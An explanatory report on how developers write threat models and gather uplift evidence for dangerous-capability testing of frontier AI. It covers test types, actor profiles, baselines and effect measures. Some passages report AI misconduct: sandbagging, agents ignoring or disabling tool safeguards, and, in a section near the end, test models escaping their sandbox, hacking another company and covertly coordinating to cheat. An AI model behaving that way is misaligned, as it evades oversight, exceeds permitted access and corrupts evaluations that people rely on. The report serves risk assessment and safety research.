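# Threat-Model Documents and Uplift Dossiers for Dangerous-Capability Evaluation of Frontier AI

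## Basic concepts: dangerous capabilities, harm and the tests developers run

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available. People use them to write software, work through scientific literature and plan projects, but some of the same abilities could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore test new models for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could remove an obstacle on a credible path to severe harm. The tests typically cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI systems that do AI research on their own, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control of it.

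Two documents contain the reasoning around these tests. A threat model sets out who could cause which harm, by which steps, and what the AI model would contribute to each step. An uplift dossier collects the evidence on how much the model would help. "Uplift" means the difference between what a person or group can achieve with the model and what they could achieve without it.

### Capability, behaviour, uplift and harm

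A locksmith can open the most common kind of front-door lock in a minute or two. She has that skill whether or not anyone asks her to use it. She refuses when a stranger with no proof of address asks her to open a door, though a good enough story might change her mind. Suppose a burglar's story persuades her to teach him to open the lock himself. The lesson helps him a lot if the lock was the only thing keeping him out, but very little if a back window was already open. How much the household then loses also depends on the alarm, the neighbours and what is in the drawers.

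Evaluators of an AI model have to distinguish between capability, behaviour, uplift and harm. Capability is what the model can do when somebody gets the best out of it. Behaviour is what the model does when a user asks, including refusing. Uplift is the difference the model makes to the user's success. Harm is the death, illness or damage that follows if the user carries out the plan and nothing stops it.

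A model often has a dangerous capability without giving users uplift or causing harm. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests mostly hides the capability, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that even people with few resources can currently bypass the refusals and use it. A model with expert knowledge may give a specialist no uplift because she already knows the material, and may give a novice none if he cannot put good advice into practice. Even large uplift on one step does not lead to harm if the person cannot manage the next one.

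### Misuse risk and NIST AI 800-1

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, issued draft guidelines on the deliberate misuse of AI models in 2025, titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The institute wrote that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone". They also depend on the motives, resources and constraints of the people who might misuse the model, on the applications that companies build around it, and on society's defences.

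Harm to public safety usually requires somebody to complete a series of steps, and a model helps with only some of them. The others may require physical infrastructure, a means of distribution or difficult manual work. The person may already have tools that do the job better than a model would. Existing controls, such as restrictions on materials with both civilian and military uses, may matter far more than anything the model can do. For these reasons, the U.S. AI Safety Institute focused its advice on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it.

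If that is right, nobody can determine a model's risk from its test results alone, however good the tests are. The risk can also change while the model stays the same, since a new screening rule may lower it and new laboratory equipment may raise it. The draft therefore advises developers to revise their estimates when conditions outside the model change. Its seven objectives run from identifying possible misuse, through measuring and reducing the risk, to monitoring the released model and disclosing how the developer manages the risk. The first objective includes writing threat models, which the draft calls threat profiles.

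The institute issued a first draft of the guidelines in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the announcement of the second draft, records comments from more than 70 experts on the first. In response, the institute put more weight on marginal risk and added appendices on measurement methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. It also adapted the advice to suit developers who release their models openly. Public comment on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. NIST's list of current drafts, updated on 2 March 2026, still includes it, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

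The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, more recently, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The newest name matches an executive order of 29 September 2026 that, according to NIST's *Super intelligence*, directs the agency to use the term "super intelligence" in its communications. Testing remains part of the centre's job, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns it to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main concerns. AI 800-1 is still a draft, and following its advice is voluntary.

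### Why developers test before release

A general-purpose model can do things its developer never planned for, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute cautions that neither the model's size nor the computing power used to train it predicts these abilities very precisely. Someone therefore has to test for them. A developer that finds a problem before release can still retrain the model, add safeguards, restrict access, or delay the release. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its output and monitoring its users. The developer has fewer of these options after release, especially if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then copy and modify the model, and the developer has almost no way to recall it.

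Company policy is another reason. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published what the Frontier Model Forum calls frontier AI safety frameworks. In these, a developer sets capability thresholds in advance. Each is a capability that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as giving people with basic technical training significant help in making and using a CBRN weapon. The developer then tests whether a model has reached a threshold. If it has, some frameworks require specified safeguards or security measures. Others require a second assessment with the safeguards in place, to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum is describing the general practice of its own members, so its account is useful for understanding how the frameworks should work but is poor evidence on whether any one company has followed its own.

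Much of the testing aims at a rule-out, a supported conclusion that the model has not reached a threshold.

### The main kinds of test

Evaluators can rarely test real misuse directly, because helping volunteers make a real weapon would be dangerous and criminal. Most tests instead use a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. Tests differ in how closely they resemble real misuse, and the more realistic ones tend to cost more.

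**Benchmarks** are the cheapest tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, often multiple-choice questions that a computer can mark, scored in the same way for every model. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for example, consists of questions on knowledge related to what malicious actors might want in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Evaluators use benchmarks to find out whether a model has a given piece of knowledge or skill, and whether it has more of it than earlier models did. The Frontier Model Forum regards comparison alone as evidence of acceptable risk if a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer has already judged safe to release. It calls this a relative capability assessment. Once the best models score close to full marks, a benchmark no longer separates them. In January 2026 CAISI issued a draft on benchmark practice,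 NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced the draft, recommends such tests particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but says they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

A more demanding test gives the model **a piece of work to do as an assistant**. Evaluators might ask it to research a complex procedure on the web and write instructions for it, or give it a computer with a command line and a practice server to break into. For written work, an expert uses a marking scheme to judge whether the instructions are precise and accurate enough to be useful. For computer tasks, the result is often clear because the program either passes its checks or fails them. Evaluators learn whether the model can complete a task, not just answer questions about it. Tests in which the model uses tools over many steps are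 called agentic evaluations. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on evaluation, mentions complications with the reliability of the agent, the design of the scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools) and the set-up of the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the test runs). Problems with any of these may cause a weak score.

In **expert red-teaming**, specialists play the part of an adversary. They talk to the model, follow up on its answers and change tactics when something fails, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. The aim is to discover what a skilled and persistent person can get out of the model, including things nobody had thought to put in a benchmark. The term covers two different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on biological evaluations describes red-teaming both as a way to draw out harmful capabilities and as a way to test safeguards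 under attack, whereas NAAIMES treats it as adversarial probing for vulnerabilities. A reader of a red-team result needs to know which of these the team was doing, and whether the model's safeguards were on or off. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests testing both versions. It also suggests comparing the team's expertise, time and resources with those of the actor in the threat model, and giving the team extra help where it falls short. It also matters if the team has more expertise than the actor, because a novice often can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

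**Uplift studies** measure most directly what people achieve with a model. Researchers give one group of participants the model and another only baseline tools such as internet search, set both the same task, and compare the results. They usually assign participants to the groups at random, as in a medical trial. In some studies, participants write plans or instructions, which experts grade. In laboratory studies, participants carry out a safe procedure and researchers measure whether it worked. This tests whether participants can make a method succeed by hand, which a written plan cannot show.

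Uplift studies are slow and expensive, and the Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers can run one for every model. It proposes running them periodically to gauge what the technology in general makes possible, then applying the findings to representative models. The studies are also artificial, because organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real actor would have to find. A study with few participants can also miss a real effect in the statistical noise, so a finding of "no uplift" should be interpreted cautiously.

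None of these tests measures harm. To estimate harm from uplift, an analyst also has to estimate how many people might try to cause it, how likely they are to follow through, and how often they would succeed outside a study. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is no agreed method for doing this.

### Choosing among the tests

Developers do not run every test on every model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises starting with cheap tests and moving to more expensive, more precise ones if the early results are unclear or worrying. This works because a model that fails a task much easier than the dangerous one probably cannot do the dangerous one either. If the model passes the easier task, it may still be unable to do the dangerous one, so the developer has to test further.

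The meaning of "further" depends on the threat model. Suppose experts believe that novices mostly fail because they lack practical laboratory skill. The developer can then test whether the model makes up for that lack. If it doesn't, the obstacle remains. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment. If no obstacle of that kind remains, the developer can turn to a threat simulation, in which people or the model work through a harmless version of a long section of the scenario. Developers often run the different tests side by side or go back and forth between them. The bottleneck approach is weak where it relies on experts to choose the bottleneck, because if they choose the wrong one, the model may help in some way that nobody tested.

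Treating a low score as evidence that a model lacks a capability also assumes that the model performed as well as it could. A low score can also come from a refusal, clumsy prompting or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model. Evaluators therefore use prompts, tools and further training to bring out a model's best performance, a process called elicitation. Some developers also keep versions with reduced refusals for testing only. Without elicitation, a developer may report how the model behaved in the test as if it were the most the model could do.

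### Where the evidence appears

The best-known published source is the system card, the report a developer issues with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card, and some bodies call it a model report. The safety frameworks contain the thresholds. Other evidence appears in companies' risk reports, research papers and reports from outside evaluators, including government institutes. Under AI 800-1, developers would also publish transparency reports. They would update these regularly, for example with each major new version of a model, and give as much detail on methods and results as they could without endangering the public.

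A list that the Frontier Model Forum attached to its biology brief shows how scattered this material is. Only six of its eighteen entries, which date from 2023 and 2024, are system cards or model cards. The others are mostly papers and posts by companies, universities, research organisations and government institutes. Twelve entries involve benchmarks and six involve controlled studies of people. The Forum warns that some entries refer to an evaluation without describing it in any depth.

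In this report, an "uplift dossier" is a file that would hold all the evidence on one model, along with the methods, limits and conclusion. The term is not established, and the file has no agreed format. Readers who want to know how much a particular model would help a particular kind of actor currently have to work it out, in general, from separate pieces of evidence.

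## What a threat-model document contains

Ideally, a developer writes its threat models before training the AI model, early enough to decide what to test. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends this in Practice 1.2 of its draft guidelines, NIST AI 800-1. That practice covers the basic elements of actor, tasks, model contribution and harm. Under Practice 1.3, the developer then estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be.

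A different list appears in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from August 2026. CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a think tank in Washington. Its list of what evaluators should measure amounts to six questions:

- What is the harmful outcome, and at what point does it become possible?
- Who is the actor, and what do they already have?
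- Which bottleneck does the model remove or weaken?
- How does this change the speed, scale, reliability or concealment of the harm, or the expertise it requires?
- What must people still do themselves, and which physical constraints remain?
- Could the same capability also help defenders?

Although neither list is a template, together they give ten fields for a threat-model document: the actor, the actor's resources, the intended harm and its scale, the threat chain, the model's contribution to each step, the remaining barriers, existing defences, likelihood and severity, uncertainty, and the events that would trigger a revision.

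### The actor and the actor's resources

Evaluators use the actor field to decide whom to imitate. If a developer writes only that it is concerned about "moderately skilled" people, one team might recruit second-year undergraduates for its study and another might recruit postdoctoral researchers. The teams could get opposite results from the same model, and nobody could say which result addressed the developer's concern.

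Many published descriptions of threat actors are vague. Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of CBRN and cyber actors in twelve developers' safety frameworks as of April 2026 for *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. Amazon described its CBRN actor only as someone who is not a subject expert, and others used labels such as "well-resourced" without explaining them. Magic, a small AI company, was unusually specific about one cyber actor, whom it described as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Anthropic described actors for CBRN but not for cyberattacks, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described none in either area. These are public policies, so some developers may have fuller descriptions in private.

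The resources field covers what the actor has before using the AI model, such as expertise, money, materials and staff. CSIS pictures the harmful outcome as a gate and these resources as rungs of a ladder that goes part of the way up to it. An AI model may supply some of the missing rungs, but evaluators can't tell which ones are missing unless the developer records what the actor already has.

Zhang proposes describing every actor by six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

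| Attribute | What it covers | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill in using, running and altering AI models | Types prompts into an existing interface | Develops methods new to the field |
| Domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful field, apart from anything AI supplies | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | The structure of the group | One person or a cluster of up to four | An institution with 100 or more members |
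| Infrastructure | Equipment and facilities already at hand | What is publicly available | Large facilities in sustained use |
| Money | Funds for acquiring more | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | How long the actor pursues the harm, including preparation | Under a day | Over six months |

Each attribute affects how evaluators should run a test. Zhang cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that models succeed more often at cyber tasks when they are allowed to process more text, which costs more. A test on a small budget therefore understates what a well-funded attacker could do. The actor's time and money also affect whether evaluators should count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in five attempts or once in a hundred.

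A single label for an actor's capability is too coarse, as two of Zhang's examples show. He describes a lone extremist with graduate training, access to a shared university laboratory, several months and almost no money, and a five-person criminal group with moderate funds that wants a payoff within a week. A developer could call both "moderately capable", but Zhang suggests different tests for them. Because the extremist already knows the science, he suggests testing whether the model helps with planning, using participants who have real expertise. Because the criminals know little about their target, he suggests testing whether the model speeds up their research over several sessions.

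Zhang describes the lone researcher as having little experience with AI beyond consumer interfaces, which matches his lowest tier of technical sophistication, but he puts the researcher in the second tier, which he defines as running one's own models. If Zhang can misapply his own tiers, evaluators at different companies will probably disagree about how to apply them, though he did not test this. His attributes also leave out motive. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to consider what actors want, whether they are willing to cause harm, and how many of them there may be.

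### Harm, threat chain and the model's contribution

A threat-model document needs to state how much harm counts as catastrophic. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve developers' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In the versions they reviewed, xAI set its limit for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An actor might be able to cause the smaller harm alone but need a large organisation to cause the larger one, so a developer that doesn't state the scale hasn't settled which threat chain it is describing.

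Scale is also separate from difficulty. In the CSIS picture, a higher gate means the outcome is harder for that actor to reach, not that it is worse. Developers that confuse the two may spend effort on an impressive but unlikely scenario and overlook an easier one that would kill as many people.

The threat chain lists the tasks between the actor's starting point and the harm. Without it, evaluators tend to test what is easy to test, usually knowledge, and never find out whether lack of knowledge was what held the actor back. A chain also lets an analyst combine the chances of success at each step, although the result can be misleading. xAI's framework breaks the design of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. Stelling and colleagues considered this breakdown the leading practice among the twelve developers.

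For each step, the developer records what the AI model adds to the tools the actor already has. This depends on the actor, since the model might fill a gap in a novice's knowledge, while an expert might use it as a collaborator or to work faster. If the developer writes only that the model provides "meaningful uplift", evaluators don't know which step to test or how large a change would matter. Stelling and colleagues found such wording in most of the frameworks.

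The Meta framework they reviewed is more detailed. One of its outcomes is an automated break-in at a large company whose network follows best security practice. In the matching scenario, AI carries out the entire operation, for ransom or to steal trade secrets, at much less than the black-market price of such services. One capability that would make this possible, according to Meta, is solving complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional. An evaluator can test for that capability and use the black-market price as a baseline. However, the entry doesn't specify an actor, so it is unclear for whom the current price is an obstacle.

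### Remaining barriers and existing defences

Barriers are the obstacles that an actor still has to overcome to cause harm after the model has helped. Some are physical, such as the need for equipment and materials. Others are organisational. A lone actor has to do every job, while a larger group can divide the work and recover from a failure. CSIS gives propaganda as an example, since an AI model can write any amount of it but the actor still needs an audience that trusts the source. A developer that writes only that "significant barriers remain" may not notice when one of them disappears. It should name each barrier, the actor it stops and the evidence that it does.

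Defences are barriers that somebody maintains on purpose. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wants developers to account for existing controls and for how well prepared society is to resist the harm. Developers can mistakenly credit defences that are planned but not yet in place. CSIS reports that an update to the federal framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA was due in August 2025 and was still unfinished a year later. A developer that assumed the update would arrive on time would have underestimated the risk for that year.

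AI may also help defenders. In a competition organised by DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown weaknesses in real software and produced 11 patches. The threat model should include such gains, but patches only work once they are installed, so the developer has to consider whether defenders will benefit before attackers do.

### Likelihood, uncertainty and revision

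The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends both numerical and descriptive estimates of likelihood and severity where possible. The number of potential actors greatly affects how many successes to expect. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, five attempts give an expected 0.005 successes and 5,000 attempts give five. If a developer writes "unlikely" without saying whether it means one attempt or all of them, readers can't tell which of these cases it is describing.

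No developer in the review by Stelling and colleagues published severity or probability scores for its scenarios. Cohere graded the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high, but did not grade particular scenarios. Nvidia had a formula that multiplied likelihood, severity and observability, but did not seem to apply it to scenarios either. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a developer puts its effort into the most serious threats.

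Developers may have good reason to withhold numbers, because the evidence behind them is thin, and they can say so in the uncertainty field. A useful entry identifies an assumption, such as "novices cannot complete this step by hand", and shows how the estimate would change if it were false. Without such an entry, the next team may mistake a guess for an established fact. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also suggests comparing past risk assessments with the effects that similar models had after release, where that information exists. A company whose forecasts have consistently been too low has reason to distrust its next one.

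Finally, the developer states which events would make it reopen the document. These should be observable, such as a new tool performing a step that previously required a specialist, because a promise of "periodic review" gives nobody a reason to act on a particular day. CSIS recommends reassessment after any material change in a model's performance. Attackers also become more skilled, and the cost of getting the best performance out of a model falls, but these changes outside the model are easier to miss. Of the twelve developers whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues reviewed, ten wrote little or nothing about monitoring such changes.

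### The same capability in different hands

One capability may need several threat models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that finds software vulnerabilities automatically, which could help both a criminal gang and a government. The gang may want quick money from many victims, while the government may want to stay hidden in one network for years. They also start with different skills, and different defences matter against each.

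The gap between a novice and a state weapons programme is wider. In the nuclear case, CSIS observes that no AI model can give an ordinary person the material, facilities or authority that a weapon requires. But AI may still lower knowledge barriers for a state that already has scientists and industry, according to a 2025 paper by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that CSIS cites. A developer that covers both in one threat model describes an average actor who doesn't exist. It may then conclude that the AI model adds little because the novice is still far from being able to build a weapon, even though the state was already close.

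A rule-out must name the actor it covers. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. No number of tests on novices would have resolved that uncertainty.

### AI models combined with biological tools

Biologists increasingly use specialised AI tools, for example to design biological molecules or predict the effects of a genetic change. Many of these tools are hard to use because users have to choose the right one, prepare its inputs, interpret its outputs and often write code to link it to others. AI agents, which can plan and use software by themselves, may take over some of this work. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief based on conversations with experts, describes two resulting risks. Agents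 may make the tools easier to use for people who could not have used them before, and may increase the maximum possible harm by helping experts do things that were previously impractical.

The two risks require separate threat models. For lower barriers, the developer asks whether the agent replaces expertise that the actor lacks. For a higher ceiling, the developer asks whether an actor who already has the expertise can use the agent to produce something an expert couldn't achieve with the tools alone. CSIS describes research from August 2026 in which scientists used AI to design genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. This advanced what experts can do, but it is poor evidence that a novice could do the same, because the work depended on specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening.

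Testing the general-purpose model and the biological tool separately can miss both risks. The model may not know enough biology to design anything, and the tool may be useless to someone who can't operate it, but together they might overcome both limitations. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends evaluating them in combination. In the threat model, the developer should name the tools it assumes the agent can reach and consider how mature they are. It should also be careful about counting on safeguards built into a single tool, because experiments suggest that agents may ignore or disable them. The Forum calls its findings preliminary and does not estimate the size of either risk.

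### Openly released weights

Zhang points out that once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can no longer change filters, watch for misuse or close accounts, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

Releasing a model's weights changes several fields of the document. The developer can't count monitoring or account bans among the defences, so it has to rely on barriers outside the model. It should also assume that some actors will modify the model, and describe what they could achieve with both current and later tools. Revising the document after release also achieves less. If new evidence shows that the threat model was wrong, the developer can warn others and decide differently about its next release, but it can't withdraw this one. The review therefore has to happen before release, even though less is known then than later.

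The baseline is also a problem, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. When OpenAI assessed its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Other leading open models did about as well, according to Zhang. Compared with what people could already download, one more open model may therefore add little risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that if developers measure risk relative to their competitors, standards could weaken across the whole industry without any one company appearing to have added much risk. Recording the total risk alongside the marginal risk would at least make this gradual change visible.

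### An AI system as the actor

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as CSIS relays it, the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. People set the underlying task, but the models carried out much of the attack on their own.

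A threat model limited to human misusers does not cover this case. Zhang's attributes fit it poorly because he defines domain knowledge as what the actor knows apart from AI. Motive is also hard to specify, since there was no malicious user. The threat model would be more useful if it recorded the goal the system was pursuing, the computing power, tools and network access its operator had given it, how many copies were running, and whether they could communicate. The barriers would be the controls around the test.

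The case also shows the value of revision triggers. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, some weeks earlier OpenAI had accidentally given impossible tasks to models in training, and the models had used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days, agents recreated the communication channel, and they later used it during the attack. If OpenAI had treated unauthorised coordination as a trigger, it would have had to reconsider the threat as well as repair the fault.

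### Paths that nobody wrote down

A threat model contains only the paths its writers thought of. This objection is hard to dismiss for a general-purpose technology. A developer could fill in every field perfectly for ten scenarios, and harm could still come from an eleventh that the document omits.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute wants developers to document how they selected their threat models and why they judged the list adequate. Their argument that the list is adequate is stronger if it is based on individual steps rather than whole scenarios, because many scenarios that begin differently need the same difficult step. A test of that step also covers scenarios nobody has written down, but the argument fails if an unforeseen path avoids the step.

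Experts can look for such paths through open-ended red-teaming, which can start before the model is finished. What they find depends on their imagination and time, and it improves the threat model only if someone adds it. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve developers 10% or less for committing to look for unknown kinds of risk in this way, and 10% or less for feeding red-team findings back into their scenarios.

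Scheduled revision catches some of the remaining gaps. Meta did comparatively well on this because it described periodic threat-modelling exercises and was prepared to add new risk areas. However, it would add them only when a model could carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end. Stelling and colleagues thought this criterion might miss dangerous capabilities below that level. Revision also comes late, so it works best when early signs appear before serious harm and the developer can still restrict the model.

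A related criticism is that some developers choose their risk categories first and model threats only within them. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve developers monitored between two and four areas, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and that most did not explain why they chose those areas and left out others. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways.

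Fixed categories help a company decide which experts to hire and which tests to build. OpenAI and Meta also published criteria for including a risk, among them that it be plausible, severe and measurable. But they did not explain why the risks they excluded failed these criteria, and requiring risks to be measurable tends to favour those that researchers already know how to study. Cohere excluded radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI partly because research on them was immature, which is a reason to be uncertain about these risks but not in itself evidence that they are small.

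The scores cover only published frameworks, and Anthropic has since replaced the version that was scored. They can't show whether a developer modelled its threats first but didn't publish the work. The selection record that the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends would show this to anyone allowed to read it, although the draft lets developers share sensitive details only with national security authorities.

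## What uplift means and how it is calculated

Uplift is a comparison between results with the AI model and without it, so a claim about uplift has to state the actor, the task, the time limit, the outcome and what the model is compared with. A complete claim would be that, among biology students with two weeks and internet search, access to the model raised the share who completed a harmless laboratory procedure from 10% to 30%. The claim "the model helps novices with biology" leaves out most of these details.

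*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such experiments, contains a similar template. This template also includes a place for a confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) and a warning about how far the result applies. A claim that doesn't fit the template is usually stronger than the study supports.

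Organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. According to the same paper, RAND, an American research institute, has used it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it for help with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. That comparison involves no people, so its result isn't comparable with that of an uplift study. The word also suggests an improvement, although some studies find none. For this reason, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls "human uplift study" a misnomer.

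### The person, the model and the two together

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, set out a framework for measuring "harmful capability uplift", by which they mean the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They recommend at least three conditions. In the first, people work without AI but with ordinary resources such as web search. In the second, the model works alone. In the third, people work with the model through the interface they would have in real life. The main measure is a ratio:

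U = score of people with the model ÷ score of people without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it.

The model's score when working alone affects how to interpret the uplift ratio, although it isn't used to calculate it. Suppose people succeed 10% of the time alone, the model succeeds 40% of the time alone, and people with the model succeed 30% of the time. The uplift ratio is 30 ÷ 10, or 3. But these users would have done better by leaving the work to the model, so the study understates what they could achieve once they learned to do that. Vaccaro and colleagues also use a synergy ratio, which divides the joint score by the higher of the two separate scores. Here it is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. If the model alone had scored only 5%, the synergy ratio would be 30 ÷ 10, or 3, which would mean that the users were contributing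 a great deal themselves.

Calculating uplift requires comparing how people score with the model and without it. A model's own score of 40% doesn't show what people could already do, and people who score 30% with the model might have reached 28% without it.

If nobody succeeds without the model, calculating the ratio means dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinite value as a sign that the model has made something newly possible, and they want such cases to receive the closest scrutiny. That makes sense if the task really was impossible before, but in a small study the zero may be due to chance. If ten people try without the model and all fail, their true success rate could still be as high as about 26%.

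The framework also treats the ratio as comparable across tasks because it has no units, but this is doubtful for marks out of 100. If plans written without the model average 10 marks and plans written with it average 20, the ratio is 2. If every plan also received 10 marks for neat presentation, the averages would be 20 and 30 and the ratio would fall to 1.5, although the model helped just as much. Success rates have a different problem, since they can't exceed 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that might concern a safety team, but no model can reach it on a task that people already complete more than 20% of the time without the model.

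Human trials are slow, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose running them mainly when a new model's forecast uplift crosses a limit, rather than for every release. They would calculate the forecast from the model's benchmark scores, using an equation fitted to earlier studies. Very little data exists for this yet, and their review lists only nine public evaluations, four of them without a sample size.

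The framework also gives two inconsistent thresholds for a good proxy task. In the main text, a proxy should account for more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks, but in the appendix a correlation of 0.25 is enough, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation.

### Absolute difference, risk ratio and odds ratio

When the outcome is success or failure, researchers usually express uplift in one of three ways. Let p₀ be the success rate without the model and p₁ the success rate with it.

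- Absolute difference = p₁ − p₀
- Risk ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀
- Odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

The uplift ratio in Vaccaro and colleagues' framework is a risk ratio when applied to success rates. Research papers also report odds ratios, because logistic regression, a common statistical method, produces them. Odds compare successes with failures, so a 10% success rate means odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11.

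An odds ratio of 4.7 means that the odds of success are 4.7 times as high, which readers easily mistake for "4.7 times as likely to succeed". Multiplying the starting odds by 4.7 and converting the result back to a rate gives the new success rate. From a starting success rate of 10%, the odds rise from 0.11 to 0.52, and the new rate is 0.52 ÷ 1.52, or about 34%. From 50%, the odds rise from 1 to 4.7, and the new rate is 4.7 ÷ 5.7, or about 82%.

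| Success rate without the model | With the model, at an odds ratio of 4.7 | Absolute difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 3.5 points | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 24 points | 3.4 |
| 50% | 82% | 32 points | 1.6 |

The odds ratio is the same in every row, while the absolute difference rises and the risk ratio falls. The absolute difference is the most direct measure for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of extra successes. A large ratio on a tiny starting rate may add fewer successes than a modest ratio on a high one. If a developer publishes both success rates, anyone can calculate all three measures.

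### Choosing a baseline

The result also depends on what the comparison group can use. In the following invented example, 15% of people succeed with a new model, and only the baseline changes.

| Baseline | Success rate at baseline | Absolute difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 1% | 14 points | 15 |
| Internet search | 5% | 10 points | 3 |
| The developer's earlier model | 12% | 3 points | 1.25 |
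| The best openly available model | 14% | 1 point | 1.07 |

A developer could truthfully describe this model as making people 15 times as likely to succeed or as adding one percentage point.

A baseline of no tools lets researchers compare studies from different years, because search engines and AI models change every year but people without either remain much the same. However, almost no real actor works without tools, and the measured uplift includes help that a library or a search engine would have given.

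Internet search is closer to what an actor had before general-purpose AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues include it in their first condition. But search without AI has become harder to provide. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now contain AI features and that much online text comes from AI. A control group with ordinary search may therefore get some help from AI, which would make the new model look less useful than it is. Researchers can block AI sites or hand out restricted laptops, but then the group no longer has the internet an actor would have.

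Comparing a model with the developer's earlier one shows what the new release changes. This suits a company that has already studied the earlier model carefully and judged it safe. The comparison only makes sense if actors could go on using the earlier model, so it doesn't work if the company is about to withdraw that model.

Openly available models matter most when a developer is deciding whether to restrict access, because the developer can't take them away from anyone. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines include existing models among the tools a developer should count in the baseline. But an open model belongs in the baseline only if the actor in the threat model can run it, and some actors have neither the hardware nor the skill.

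Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control group inside a study from the reference point used to compare results across studies or over time. A study with a good control group can still mislead if a developer later compares its result with the wrong reference point. The experts they interviewed wanted researchers to state both and match them to the decision the study will inform.

### When the baseline moves

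Suppose a developer releases five models in succession, approving each one because it makes an actor only 20% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. These increases compound, so after five releases the actor is about 2.5 times as likely to succeed as at the start (1.2^5 ≈ 2.49). An actor who began with a 2% chance of success would now have about a 5% chance.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, discuss this as the "boiling frog" problem, which they credit to a 2025 paper by Alaga and Chen. They found developers using several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. They argue that shifting baselines can hide a rise in total risk. Comparison with competitors, which Stelling and colleagues also warned about, may speed up that rise and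 create a false sense of safety. Because companies share no common baseline, outsiders also can't add up the increases.

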